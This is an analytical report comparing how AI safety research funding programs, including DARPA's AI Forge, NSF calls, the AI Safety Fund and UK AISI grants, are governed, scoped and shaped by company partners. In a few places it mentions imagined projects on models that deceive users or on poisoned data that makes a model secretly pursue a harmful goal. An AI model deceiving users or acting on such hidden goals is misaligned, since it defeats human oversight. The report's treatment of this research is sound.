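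### Where the AI Forge agenda came from

The White House chose AI Forge's three broad topics: interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. It called for DARPA to lead a program on them in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which DARPA quotes in the report on critical AI challenges.

In January 2026, a workshop turned those topics into research challenges. It brought together eight frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models) and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA's report doesn't name the companies. In the talk *Frontier AI for National Security*, Marge (2026), the DARPA manager who runs the program, says NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology also attended. Neither Marge nor DARPA mentions universities at the workshop, although only universities and military academies may lead the projects.

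The report came out in June with 15 challenges, five for each topic. DARPA has described the companies' role in it in several ways. According to the report, the challenges "draw from" the workshop, the Action Plan and conversations with the plan's authors. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information about universities' capabilities, states that participants defined the challenges during the workshop. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a letter from Marge posted on LessWrong, describes a report developed "in collaboration with" the companies and the officials. In the first account the companies were one source among several, while in the other two they were closer to co-authors.

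One sign that an agency and its partner already agreed is that the agency's plans contained the partner's topics before the two talked. The three broad topics meet this test because they appeared in the Action Plan six months before the workshop, though companies may have lobbied for them earlier. Checking the 15 challenges the same way would require a draft from before the workshop.

DARPA says the participants reached consensus, which may have allowed any company to block a challenge it disliked. If so, the companies didn't block every challenge that was inconvenient for them. One challenge is to trace an AI system's failures to their causes without access to its internals, so that operators can assign accountability. A company might prefer that nobody could do this with its products, but the participating military and intelligence agencies are potential customers and have good reasons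 to want it.

Another challenge concerns AI systems that keep learning from new data after deployment. DARPA's report says the operational benefits of such systems outweigh the risks, and calls for research to make them secure. A study of whether the military should use them at all would be hard to fit into this challenge. Companies and military agencies could both have wanted this wording, so it is weak evidence of which influenced the other.

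Asking a group of companies for a joint view also comes close to what the Federal Advisory Committee Act covers. DARPA didn't explain in its announcements how it treated the workshop under that law.

#### The second list of challenges

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months. By autumn 2026, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges for the second cycle in place of the original 15. It also referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

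The new list has a fourth topic, AI assurance, but its two challenges resemble earlier ones. In the first cycle, the interpretability topic included a challenge on evaluating AI systems for scientific discovery, and the control topic included one on predicting how well AI agents would perform in real missions. Other subjects, such as benchmarks for adversarial robustness, no longer have their own challenge, though researchers may be able to fit them under a broader one. The list on the website doesn't show who asked for the changes.

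The revision can't have drawn on finished projects, because AI Forge projects last 12 months and universities had only begun to respond to the program in June. The people who revised the agenda must have relied on other information, such as universities' proposals, new developments in AI, or advice from the companies and agencies.

### Who selects the projects

Universities first join the AI Forge Forum. Riverside Research then posts the call to the forum's members. According to GovSignals, Riverside sends the submissions to the Governing Council, which decides who may present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Riverside notifies the teams and negotiates a subcontract with each winner. At the end, the teams demonstrate their results to the council.

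On paper, Riverside doesn't choose grantees, but it has some discretion over who works on a project, because a university needs its approval to bring in subcontractors, consultants or industry partners. The program's published answers to applicants exclude national laboratories and nonacademic federal agencies from such partnerships, but don't mention the AI companies that helped set the challenges. In Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF barred employees of its outside funders from taking any part in a proposal.

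The Governing Council's membership is mostly unknown. In a diagram of the program, Marge names DARPA as lead and NSF as co-lead. The diagram puts the AI companies on a Scientific Advisory Board and includes a National Security Advisory Board, presumably for the defense and intelligence agencies. No member list or voting rules for the council appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has a seat or a vote.

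The diagram makes it less likely that companies have a vote, since governments usually create advisory boards to give advice. But companies also belong to the forum that, according to DARPA's launch announcement, is to "fund, guide, and manage" the projects. This suggests that they have a larger role. The forum could still work mainly through the council, with companies only advising.

Marge's diagram also lists "project selection" separately from "approve project ventures". Perhaps advisers recommend projects and the council approves them. The companies could then have considerable real authority without a vote, unless the council has its own experts check the recommendations.

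### What the companies give and get

Marge's diagram lists "frontier model credits" and "compute" (computing power) as resources for the projects. The companies are the most likely source, because DARPA wants the forum to combine academic talent with their models and computing. The diagram labels the government's contribution "base funding", which leaves room for others to add money, but there is no public record of any company doing so.

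In the first cycle, applicants had to estimate the computing or model credits they needed but leave cloud costs out of the project budget. Someone else therefore pays those costs, but GovSignals doesn't specify who. If the companies donate the credits, they are paying part of the program's cost, much as Amazon Web Services did in the Alignment Project. If the government buys the credits, the companies are suppliers earning revenue from AI Forge. It is too early to call them co-funders without knowing who pays.

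A company that donates computing credits would also have more influence than one that sells them, because a donor might be free to refuse a project it disliked, while a seller would usually be bound by contract to provide the credits. The program set no fixed limit on computing per project, so whoever approves the credits could effectively decide how large an experiment can be.

The kind of access matters as well as the amount. The first cycle used cloud services and did not let universities host the models themselves. Model credits usually let researchers query a model but not examine its internal workings. A team that wanted to do so with a company's best model might therefore need special permission from that company, even after winning an award. It could instead study a model with publicly available weights, but its findings might not apply to the systems the military buys.

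DARPA says the companies gain a way to "expand national security credibility" and align themselves with US policy priorities. "Most importantly," the agency adds, "it allows AI companies to leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent".

Marge's diagram lists more specific benefits, apparently for the companies: intellectual property, early software releases, a pool of talent, and security clearances for facilities, arranged through DARPA. DARPA told universities that forum participants would share the intellectual property from the projects, preferably under liberal open-source licenses. Other companies could also use openly licensed results, but forum participants might see them earlier.

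The companies could also learn a lot about the universities. DARPA asked each university to name its key researchers, describe its computing facilities and defense partnerships, and rank the three topics by interest. It warned that it would share the responses with national security representatives from frontier AI companies once those companies joined the forum, and it received nearly 130. This is far more information than Amazon got in the fairness program, where NSF gave it only totals. But the universities were describing their capabilities, not proposing projects, and DARPA told them to leave out confidential information.

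DARPA wanted the companies and other advisers to use the responses for technical review and program development. According to Marge's letter, the responses would also inform the call for abstracts. If any companies joined the forum early enough, they may therefore have had a second chance to influence the call, after the workshop.

DARPA justifies involving them by arguing that the companies neglect important security problems with no immediate commercial payoff, while universities lack the models and computing to study those problems properly. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads NSF's technology and partnerships directorate, made a similar case in NSF's announcement, describing AI Forge as linking the companies' advances with university research and the intelligence community's needs.

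This is a strong argument for getting computing and model access from the companies, but a weaker one for letting them help set the agenda. Companies know a lot about where their models fail, and researchers could waste a year without that knowledge. But a company that hopes to sell to the military would also benefit if the research produced tests its own models were likely to pass.

### The first cycle

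The first cycle's rules left some of the selection to the universities. Each could submit only one abstract, a summary of up to five pages that addressed a single challenge. With 129 institutions taking part, the council could receive at most 129 abstracts, compared with more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project. A university with several good teams had to choose one before the council saw anything. University administrators also had to sign a letter of endorsement, which gave them a reason to back the team they thought the council would like best.

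Other rules narrowed the field further:

- The principal investigator, who leads the project, had to spend at least 20 percent of their working time on it.
- Only US citizens and permanent residents could lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign nationals needed approval before taking part in the pitch phase.
- A project could cost up to $1.5 million, including overhead but not cloud computing. In June, DARPA had mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more.
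- Universities generally had to pay for their own travel to Pitch Day, though teams could present online.
- Teams were to release their results under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0.

DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year. If it made ten, and all 129 institutions submitted an abstract in each of the year's two cycles, about one abstract in 26 would succeed. Unsuccessful universities may reapply, but only with an idea that matches the next cycle's challenges. The change from 15 challenges to nine could therefore force some of them to develop a new idea.

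GovSignals lists the first cycle as closed. No awards appear to be public, and the program's website showed no active projects or published outcomes. There is therefore no evidence yet about which kinds of project the council prefers or whether the winners have ties to the companies.

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is privately funded, so companies can't use it to direct public money. *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, an announcement by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes it as an initiative of more than $10 million. The Forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, contributed to the fund. So did Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The announcement doesn't give each funder's share.

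These companies had a conflict of interest because they were paying for research into the capabilities and risks of the kind of models they sell. The Meridian Institute administered the fund's first round independently of them. According to the announcement, the fund would also give grants to independent researchers, make the results public, and have independent evaluation of frontier models as one of its main goals.

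Even with those promises, an administrator could run the fund independently while following a scope and a list of candidates that the funders approved. The announcement does not rule this out or identify who made the final choice of grantees. OpenAI was more explicit when it contributed to the Alignment Project, saying that its grant did not influence the existing selection process.

In the first round, the grants went to "solicited grantees", researchers whom the fund had approached, so whoever chose which researchers to approach largely decided who received money. Inviting researchers can get money to well-known experts quickly, but it gives critics of the companies no opportunity to apply. The fund planned open calls for later rounds, which would reduce this problem.

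An Advisory Committee was to give guidance on further ways to share the funded work. The announcement doesn't name the committee's members or mention any role for it in choosing grantees. The fund invited researchers to comment on its planned research agenda, so people outside the companies had at least one way to suggest topics.

The fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of advanced general-purpose models, no matter who chose the grantees. This rule has a practical basis, because outside researchers can rarely get access to anything else. But it excludes models that companies have not yet released, which outsiders know least about. Even an independent administrator can choose only from the projects that such a rule allows.

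| | AI Forge | AI Safety Fund, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | US government; company contributions unclear | Four AI companies and several philanthropic funders |
| Intermediary | Riverside Research | Meridian Institute |
| Entry | One abstract per university | Invitation |
| Final choice | Governing Council | Decision-maker not named in the announcement |
| Companies' formal role | Advisory board; any vote unclear | Funders |
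| Required subject | One of the published challenges | Deployed frontier models |

### What an intermediary changes

An intermediary separates researchers from funders only if it makes decisions the funders would otherwise make. In AI Forge, the council makes those decisions, so Riverside does little to separate researchers from the government or from any company with influence over the council. A company-funded program has more to gain from that separation. Its administrator could approve a project that embarrassed one of the funders, and the funder could truthfully deny having a say. But an administrator that depends on the same companies for its next contract has a reason to avoid such projects.

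The clearest advantage DARPA hopes for is speed. Marge contrasts rigid government procurement that takes years with AI Forge's six-month cycles, and DARPA asked universities whether they had ever completed a subcontract within 30 days of selection. A nonprofit with a contract already in place can add subcontracts without starting a new federal purchase each time. AI Forge hasn't yet shown that it can be faster than the Alignment Project, which took almost seven months from opening applications to announcing its grants, without such an intermediary handling the whole process.

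Short projects can also make researchers more dependent on their funders. A team with a one-year award must start looking for new money within months, and may avoid results that would annoy the people judging the next round. Grants from the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program could last up to four years, which gave researchers more time to pursue an unwelcome finding.

The public will probably see less of AI Forge than of an ordinary NSF program. NSF publishes its calls publicly, while Riverside posts AI Forge's call to members of a forum that universities must apply to join. The public question-and-answer page covers many of the rules but leaves out the full evaluation criteria. For instance, the answer about whether universities had to share the cost only referred applicants to a section of the call about those criteria.

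The Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies but generally not to a private nonprofit's own files. Someone who wanted the council's scores or minutes could ask DARPA or NSF, but emails between Riverside and a company might be unavailable unless an agency also had copies. GovSignals plans to publish basic information about each project, so the winners' names should eventually be available.

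The AI Safety Fund, too, promised to publish the names of its grantees and their results. But none of its backers is an agency that must answer records requests, so outsiders can learn how it chose the people it approached only from what the fund and its backers decide to release.

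## Tracks, topic examples and required sections as ways to steer a call

Drafters shape proposals through tracks, topic examples, application forms and budget limits, as well as through scope clauses. These look administrative and so attract less attention, but a co-funder with no vote on the grantees could use them to influence which proposals reviewers see.

### Tracks with their own money

Proposals in an earmarked track compete only with each other, so a co-funder that gets a track for its preferred subject doesn't have to worry that reviewers will choose good work on something else.

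NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), a call for large research centers, had three tracks, which NSF called themes. NSF and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science, each planned to spend up to $20 million on the theme of AI for astronomy. Intel helped pay for a theme on materials research, and the bank Capital One helped pay for a theme called "Strengthening AI". No theme was devoted to biology, but a team that wanted to use AI in that field could apply under Strengthening AI if it also took on that theme's goals.

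One of those goals was alignment, and NSF wrote that "proposals must include rigorous plans to evaluate this capability". There is no public sign that Capital One asked for this. Applicants could also opt out of consideration for funding from a particular partner, an option NSF doesn't appear to have offered in the fairness program.

Government co-funders use tracks too. NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, a 2021 call, covered machines that combine computing with physical parts, such as self-driving cars and medical devices. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture planned to contribute $5 million, and the call gave "strong preference" to two of its topics, connected communities and real-time analysis of farm data.

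In that call, NSF described each partner's interests under the partner's name, so applicants could see which partner wanted what. In the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call, NSF merged the three funders' goals into one text.

### Topic examples

Drafters often introduce a list of topics with a phrase such as "including but not limited to". The list excludes nothing, but applicants whose subject is on it can expect reviewers to see it as relevant, while others may have to use part of a short proposal to argue that their work fits the call.

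In the 2019 fairness call, NSF encouraged work in all application areas, "including but not limited to" speech, language, computer vision, logistics, educational technology and decision-making. This list is very weak evidence that Amazon influenced the call. Amazon had an obvious commercial interest in speech and logistics, since it sells a voice assistant and runs a huge delivery network. But speech, language and vision are standard fields of AI research that NSF would probably have listed for any partner, so only logistics stands out.

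NSF can weaken the effect of a list of examples by telling applicants they aren't bound by it. In the AI institutes call, it described its astronomy examples as "not prescriptive".

### Award sizes

Budget limits affect which teams apply and what they propose. In 2019, NSF required fairness proposals to request between $750,000 and $1.25 million. A researcher who needed $200,000 to audit one face-recognition system would have had to propose a bigger project or seek funding elsewhere. The cyber-physical call had a small-project class for budgets of up to $500,000.

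NSF also expected the lead investigator on a fairness project to have expertise in computer science. A sociologist who studied how people experience automated decisions could join a team but would have had trouble leading one.

For each Safe Learning-Enabled Systems deadline, NSF planned to fund up to five Foundation projects of at most $800,000 each and up to four Synergy projects of at most $1.5 million each. At those maximums, Foundation projects would receive $4 million and Synergy projects $6 million, which together equal the program's yearly budget of $10 million. Synergy projects, which had to meet an additional requirement on testing, could therefore receive up to 60 percent of the money.

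NSF commonly divides a competition by project size, so these limits are poor evidence of a partner's influence. They can still greatly affect which research is possible.

### Documents outside the call

Drafters can also cite a separate document that sets priorities. In the fairness call, NSF cited a report on machine learning by the National Academies and Britain's Royal Society, along with a 2018 workshop that set out a theoretical research agenda for fairness. Applicants could ignore both, although a proposal that addressed the same problems would look like a good match. In AI Forge, each proposal had to address a challenge from a published list.

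A co-funder could influence such a document long before anyone drafts a call. The agency could then cite a respected outside body as the source of priorities that the co-funder had helped set.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $309,441 to the National Academies for research on machine learning in safety-critical environments. The grant shows how a funder can pay for work that agencies may later treat as neutral guidance, though this is an ordinary way to get expert advice and NSF cited no such study in the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call.

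### Four required sections in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF gave applicants to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems a detailed form to follow. Within a project description of at most 15 pages, NSF required four sections with exact headings:

- **Components:** the parts of the system and why they are appropriate for it.
- **Rationale:** a plain-language account of what safety means for the whole system, on a mathematical or empirical basis, and why it is critical.
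- **Safety Plan:** the assumptions about the environment under which the system is safe, and techniques for establishing how far it has the promised safety properties.
- **Validation:** a plan to test those techniques through simulation, prototypes and integration with actual systems, including small-scale ones.

NSF's rule was to return without review any proposal that lacked one of these sections. The same four headings were also review criteria, alongside intellectual merit and broader impacts, so an applicant with a weak safety plan could lose to one with a stronger plan.

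The form suits some kinds of safety research much better than others. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a drone will avoid obstacles in winds below a certain speed. They can name the components, define safety as avoiding collisions, state the wind limit as an assumption, and fly a small drone to check the result.

Suppose another researcher wants to search a language model for signs that it has learned to deceive people. NSF welcomed this general kind of work in the call's introduction, writing that safety may require interpreting a model's internal logic. But the researcher would still have to define safety for the whole system and list the conditions under which it holds, which is difficult when the project is meant to discover what could go wrong.

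NSF softened the requirement by accepting empirical evidence as well as proof, and it repeated this choice several times. This might reflect a compromise between people who wanted mathematical guarantees and people who wanted experiments, or equally NSF's usual preference for broad calls.

The four sections also have a good justification unrelated to a partner. AI safety was becoming popular, and some researchers would have been tempted to attach the label to ordinary machine-learning projects. This is harder to do when applicants have to define safety and explain how they will test for it.

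#### The requirement to test an actual system

Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system, meaning one with parts that learn from data. NSF warned that it would return Synergy proposals that lacked them. A purely theoretical team was therefore limited to a Foundation project of up to $800,000.

The rule also favored researchers with access to suitable systems. A robotics laboratory could use its own machines, but a team that wanted to use a company's best language model would have had the same access problem as in AI Forge.

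### Real systems in the fairness call

In the fairness program, NSF also required proposals in 2019 to include three labeled sections, on transformative research, embedding innovations in real systems, and evaluation. It would return a proposal that lacked any of them. In the section on real systems, applicants had to describe how their research would include "development and testing, pilots, implementations, or deployments". NSF then asked reviewers how effectively each proposal embedded its innovations in real systems and made them widely available.

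This requirement favored research that makes AI systems fairer while people keep using them. It was an awkward fit for projects that might conclude that courts or employers should not use AI at all for some decision. It was also awkward for theorists, who had to complete the section on real systems even if they were proving that certain definitions of fairness contradict each other, which was one of NSF's examples of suitable work.

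NSF didn't need Amazon to suggest tests on actual systems, because it had already required them in its cyber-physical program, which no company helped fund. Amazon could still benefit from research that was ready to use in products. NSF also wrote that the joint program should contribute to AI systems that are "readily accepted and deployed", a goal that any company selling AI would share.

### Where the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems wording came from

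Outsiders can look for a partner's influence by comparing a call with earlier texts. The closest known match for parts of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author, was then at the University of California, Berkeley, and had an Open Philanthropy fellowship.

Besides the cyber-physical call, the most relevant of NSF's earlier calls is *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)*, which funded mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying computer systems. HigherGov, a grants database, reproduces the call's summary in *Formal Methods in the Field*.

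| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023) | Earlier text | Source of the earlier text | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities, and are deployed in high-stakes settings" | "rapidly increasing in size", "acquiring new capabilities", "deployed in high-stakes settings" | Hendrycks and colleagues | Almost identical, in the same order |
| "more than improving accuracy, efficiency, and scalability" | "beyond just accuracy, speed, and scalability" | Hendrycks and colleagues | Very close |
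| "evaluated pointwise" | "tested pointwise" | Hendrycks and colleagues | Close, with an unusual word |
| "unknown unknowns" | "unknown unknowns" | Hendrycks and colleagues | Identical, but a common phrase |
| "tail-risks" | "tail risks" | Hendrycks and colleagues | Identical, but a common phrase |
| "competently achieving unintended objectives" | "competent errors" | Hendrycks and colleagues | Similar idea |
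| "inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models" | "inspect models" | Hendrycks and colleagues | Loose |
| "integration with actual (including sub-scale) learning-enabled systems" | "integration with real (including sub-scale) cyber-physical systems" | NSF, cyber-physical call | Almost identical |
| "must include experimentation on an actual learning-enabled system" | "must include experimentation on an actual cyber-physical system" | NSF, cyber-physical call | Identical except for the type of system |
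| "rigorous evidence", "mathematical proof" | "rigorous and reproducible methodologies", "provable guarantees" | HigherGov, formal methods call | Similar idea |

The first row is the best evidence that NSF borrowed from Hendrycks and colleagues. Two writers are unlikely to make the same three points in the same order and in nearly the same words by chance. The word "pointwise" is also evidence, because both texts use it to argue that testing a model on individual cases reveals too little about its safety. "Unknown unknowns" and "tail risks" are weaker evidence, since both terms are common in engineering and finance and NSF could have picked them up elsewhere.

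Most of the language shared with Hendrycks and colleagues is in the call's introduction, where NSF explains why safety matters. The closest matches with the cyber-physical call are in the rules for applicants, which can eliminate a proposal before review.

NSF staff probably reused those rules from the agency's earlier calls. David Corman, the first program officer listed on the cyber-physical call, was also one of the four listed on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. NSF added required sections to the cyber-physical program in 2018, including a plan for evaluation and experiments, years before its partnership with Open Philanthropy.

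NSF also left out much of the agenda that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. Their paper devoted a section to defending models against deliberate attack, a topic NSF excluded. They also wanted research on teaching machines human values, and AI tools that would detect cyberattacks or help political leaders make forecasts. NSF listed none of these as topics.

#### What the comparison can prove

The two texts share vocabulary, and the closest matches make it likely that someone involved in the call knew the 2021 paper. The matches are not enough to identify that person. Hendrycks might have supplied a draft, Open Philanthropy might have recommended the paper, or a program officer might have read it and copied a useful sentence.

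The paper's connections don't point to a single funder either. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that he also had an NSF fellowship, and two of his coauthors worked at Google and OpenAI. By the same reasoning, someone could cite the matches as evidence that those companies influenced the call, although neither helped fund the program.

The comparison is also weak because it starts with texts where a match seems likely. A fairer test would compare the call with hundreds of AI safety papers and check how often NSF calls without a private partner contain equally close matches. Some borrowing is normal, since drafters regularly draw on published research.

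NSF was interested in the reliability of learning systems before the year of negotiation that led to the 2023 call, so even if Open Philanthropy is shown to have suggested a sentence in that call, NSF staff may already have wanted it. In the 2021 cyber-physical call, NSF listed safety and verification among its core research areas and asked what verification means for autonomous systems that learn from experience. The formal methods program had also included machine learning among its original fields.

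A workshop is weaker evidence of prior interest. According to CHAI's *Progress Report*, NSF paid for 51 people to meet in Berkeley in October 2022 and produce a research agenda for verifiable AI systems. The evidence is weaker because the negotiations had probably been going on for months by then, and because a different NSF program funded the workshop.

The cyber-physical call has no comparable passages on inspecting a model's internal logic or on systems that competently pursue the wrong objective. If outsiders changed what NSF wanted to fund, these topics are among the most likely examples. But AI also changed a great deal between 2021 and 2023, and NSF staff could have become interested in these topics independently.

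### Accounts of how the call came about

The Center for AI Safety (2023), a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, makes the most direct claim of outside influence. It reported in its review of the year that it "helped initiate and advise" a $20 million NSF fund for AI safety, evidently Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. This would be a simple explanation for the resemblance to Hendrycks's paper.

The claim is vague, however, because advising could mean anything from suggesting reviewers to writing paragraphs of the call. The center also made the claim in a newsletter where it asked readers for donations, so it had a reason to emphasize its role.

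The center received money from one of NSF's partners. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) records a February 2023 grant of $1,433,000, which Open Philanthropy recommended. NSF published the call that same month. The grant was for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop on defending AI against attack, and competition prizes. Nothing in the record connects it to the center's advice to NSF. But if the center helped shape the call, one of NSF's advisers got part of its money from a co-funder, and applicants could not have learned this from the call.

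Hendrycks also wrote the LessWrong post announcing the program, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*. He highlighted three passages in it: one on interpreting a model's internal logic, one on monitoring for hazards and unusual behavior, and a clause excluding projects that increase safety mainly by improving ordinary performance. These were presumably among the parts he valued most. Anyone who obtained earlier drafts could start by checking when each passage first appeared.

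In their own accounts, the funders give NSF more of the credit. Open Philanthropy describes its grant as support for NSF's program. When NSF announced $10.9 million in awards, it named both partners but presented the program as evidence of its own commitment to AI safety. Both descriptions may be accurate, but an agency has a reason to present a program as its own, and a foundation may prefer its ideas to have NSF's authority.

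The call lists four program officers, none of whom appears to have described publicly how they wrote it. They would be the best people to ask whether its opening sentence came from a partner, an adviser or their own reading.

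## What counts as AI safety in each call

Funders define AI safety so differently that a strong proposal for one call could be ineligible for another. The differences might reflect a co-funder's interests, but they might also reflect government policy or advances in AI between calls.

The UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants are a useful comparison because they seem to have used only public money. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, opened them in 2024 and ran them with two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. It named no company or foundation as a partner.

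### Five definitions

#### Fairness in AI

NSF and Amazon aimed for "trustworthy" systems that people would readily accept. In the 2021 call, NSF reasoned that broad acceptance depends on trustworthiness, which in turn depends on being able to assess and demonstrate fairness, transparency and accountability.

One objection is that acceptance describes users rather than the system. A company can increase it with good advertising, and people are sometimes right to reject a system even if it treats every group equally.

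Fairness is also hard to define. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women who apply for a job are qualified. A perfectly accurate hiring model would select 60 men and 40 women, which violates statistical parity because parity requires selecting the same share of each group. A model that selected 50 of each would satisfy parity, but it would reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. NSF acknowledged such conflicts and wanted policy makers, business leaders and the justice system, among others, to help choose the measure of fairness. It did not list the people whom the systems judge, although the program's topics included participatory design.

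#### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In the NSF call, safety means that "undesirable system behaviors do not arise" after deployment. NSF counted crashes, prediction errors and silent failures as undesirable. An example of a silent failure is a system that reports high confidence in a situation unlike any in its training.

The main argument for requiring a precise definition of safety and rigorous evidence for it is that nobody can check a vague claim. The main difficulty is that a general-purpose language model has too many uses for one precise specification to cover. NSF conceded that verifying a system for every possible input may be impossible, and it accepted evidence from realistic but pessimistic test conditions.

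Excluding defense against adversaries is harder to justify scientifically. The same weakness can lead to both accidents and attacks, although engineers often treat accidents as a matter of safety and attacks as a matter of security. Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist who advises the Alignment Project, argues on UK AISI's website that provable guarantees are essential because AI is an attractive target for attacks.

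NSF may have wanted to avoid overlap between its programs. In the fairness call, it directed proposals on differential privacy, a mathematical way to protect personal data, to its Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program. Research on attacks against AI could have gone there too.

#### Systemic AI Safety Grants

The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) defines systemic safety as safeguarding societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of AI deployment. Model safety means making the models themselves safer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* illustrates the difference with an example about misinformation. Helping people identify trustworthy digital content was in scope, but training a model to give more factual answers was not.

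AISI justified the program by arguing that risk depends on where and how people use a model as well as on the model itself. The call's definition is so broad that it could cover almost any social research on advanced AI. But AISI discouraged work on the most distant risks, because it was less interested in capabilities more than five years away.

#### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project's two research questions concern actions by AI systems that pose risks to "our collective security". Similarly, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works on AI that autonomously pursues a harmful course of action outside human control. The institute's *UK AISI's Alignment Team* gives a reason for this focus: "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

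"Collective security" is a vague standard, and AISI does not define it in its guidance to applicants. Zico Kolter, another of the project's advisers, says the goals may be simple to state, but making them concrete will take much more research. "Collective security" also seems to leave out serious harm to individuals, such as a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error.

#### AI Forge

DARPA defines three research fields instead of safety as a whole: interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The aim of control is to build systems that "reliably execute human intent".

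The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* says these fields matter for national security because developers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behavior hard to predict, and so hard to use where lives are at stake. LawAI, a legal research group, welcomed the plan's attention to interpretability for this reason.

A system that reliably does what its operator wants can still endanger everyone else, which is a serious limitation in a program about warfare. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticizes military use of advanced AI on different grounds, warning that the models' cyber vulnerabilities could threaten national security. DARPA could reply that AI Forge pays for research on those vulnerabilities.

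The word "control" also means different things in the two newest programs. In the Alignment Project, it means containing a system that may be trying to do harm. DARPA uses it more broadly, to include training a model to pursue the right goals, which AISI would call alignment.

### Five imaginary projects

The practical effect of these definitions is easier to see with specific proposals. Suppose five teams want to do the following:

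- **Bias audit:** develop a new statistical test and use it to check whether a hiring model ranks equally qualified men and women differently.
- **Drone verification:** prove that a neural network steering a drone will avoid obstacles, using a method that works for other machines too.
- **Interpretability:** search inside a language model for signs that it is deceiving its users.
- **Poisoned data:** protect a model against someone who plants harmful examples in its training data.
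- **Jobs:** survey employers to find out how advanced AI will affect their workers over the next three years.

The table rates each project against the published scope of each call. Program staff could have decided the doubtful cases either way.

| Project | Fairness in AI (2021) | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023) | Systemic AI Safety Grants (2024) | Alignment Project (2025) | AI Forge, first cycle (2026) |
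|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | In: "detecting bias in systems as they are operating" | Doubtful: bias could be an "undesirable" behavior, but is not a listed notion of safety | Doubtful: societal biases are in, work on models is out | Out: no threat to "our collective security" | Out: no matching challenge |
| Drone verification | Out: not "driven by fairness considerations" | In: "autonomous and cyber-physical systems" | Out: concerns the model itself | Doubtful: a crash is an error, not a harmful action the system attempts | Doubtful: fits "human intent", but the control challenges focus on foundation models and agents |
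| Interpretability | Doubtful: "explainability" is in, but fairness must drive the project | In: "interpreting the internal logic of learned models" | Out: concerns the model itself | In: the agenda requests tools that look inside models | In: challenge on causal interpretability |
| Poisoned data | Out: not "driven by fairness considerations" | Out: "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries" | Out: concerns the model itself | Doubtful: security is in "if linked to AI safety and security risks" | In: "Resilience to Training Data Compromise" |
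| Jobs | Out: no "computational innovation" | Out: not about the safety of a learning-enabled system | In: "Economy and the labour market" | Out: addresses neither research question | Out: no matching challenge |

No project is clearly eligible for every call, and only the interpretability project is clearly eligible for more than one. Of the 25 combinations of project and call, seven are eligible, six are doubtful and twelve are ineligible.

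Small changes to a project could change several of these ratings. The bias audit would be ineligible even for the fairness program if the team used only standard tests, because NSF required computational innovation. The audit would fit the Systemic AI Safety Grants better if the team studied what happens when thousands of employers rely on the same few hiring models. The drone team could strengthen its case for AI Forge by using a controller built on a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt for many purposes.

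The poisoned-data project could fit the Alignment Project if the planted examples made a model secretly pursue a harmful goal. AISI encouraged researchers to apply if they were unsure about scope, and UK AISI told them that projects on new threats were eligible if relevant to AI safety. DARPA was much more specific. It thought that clean data probably couldn't be guaranteed at internet scale, so it asked for ways to limit the damage from undetected bad data.

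The jobs survey is out of scope in almost every call because unemployment, however severe, is not an action that an AI system takes. An economist could apply to the Alignment Project, since UK AISI accepted nontechnical applications, but the survey would still fail for this reason.

### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Some researchers think AI safety should include discrimination, misinformation and other harms that people already experience. Others want to concentrate on catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the loss of human control over AI. In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute's official description covered both. The institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* says AI safety aims to protect society from "present and future harms".

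The disagreement became more public in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the narrower approach could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed".

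Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) defended it in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He argued that the institute should study the most serious risks, including those from the models themselves and from people who misuse them. His department would deal with bias through other work, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge.

This specialization does little harm if someone else pays for the research the institute leaves out. Kyle's letter named a program but not a budget, so it only partly answered Birtwistle, who had said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms.

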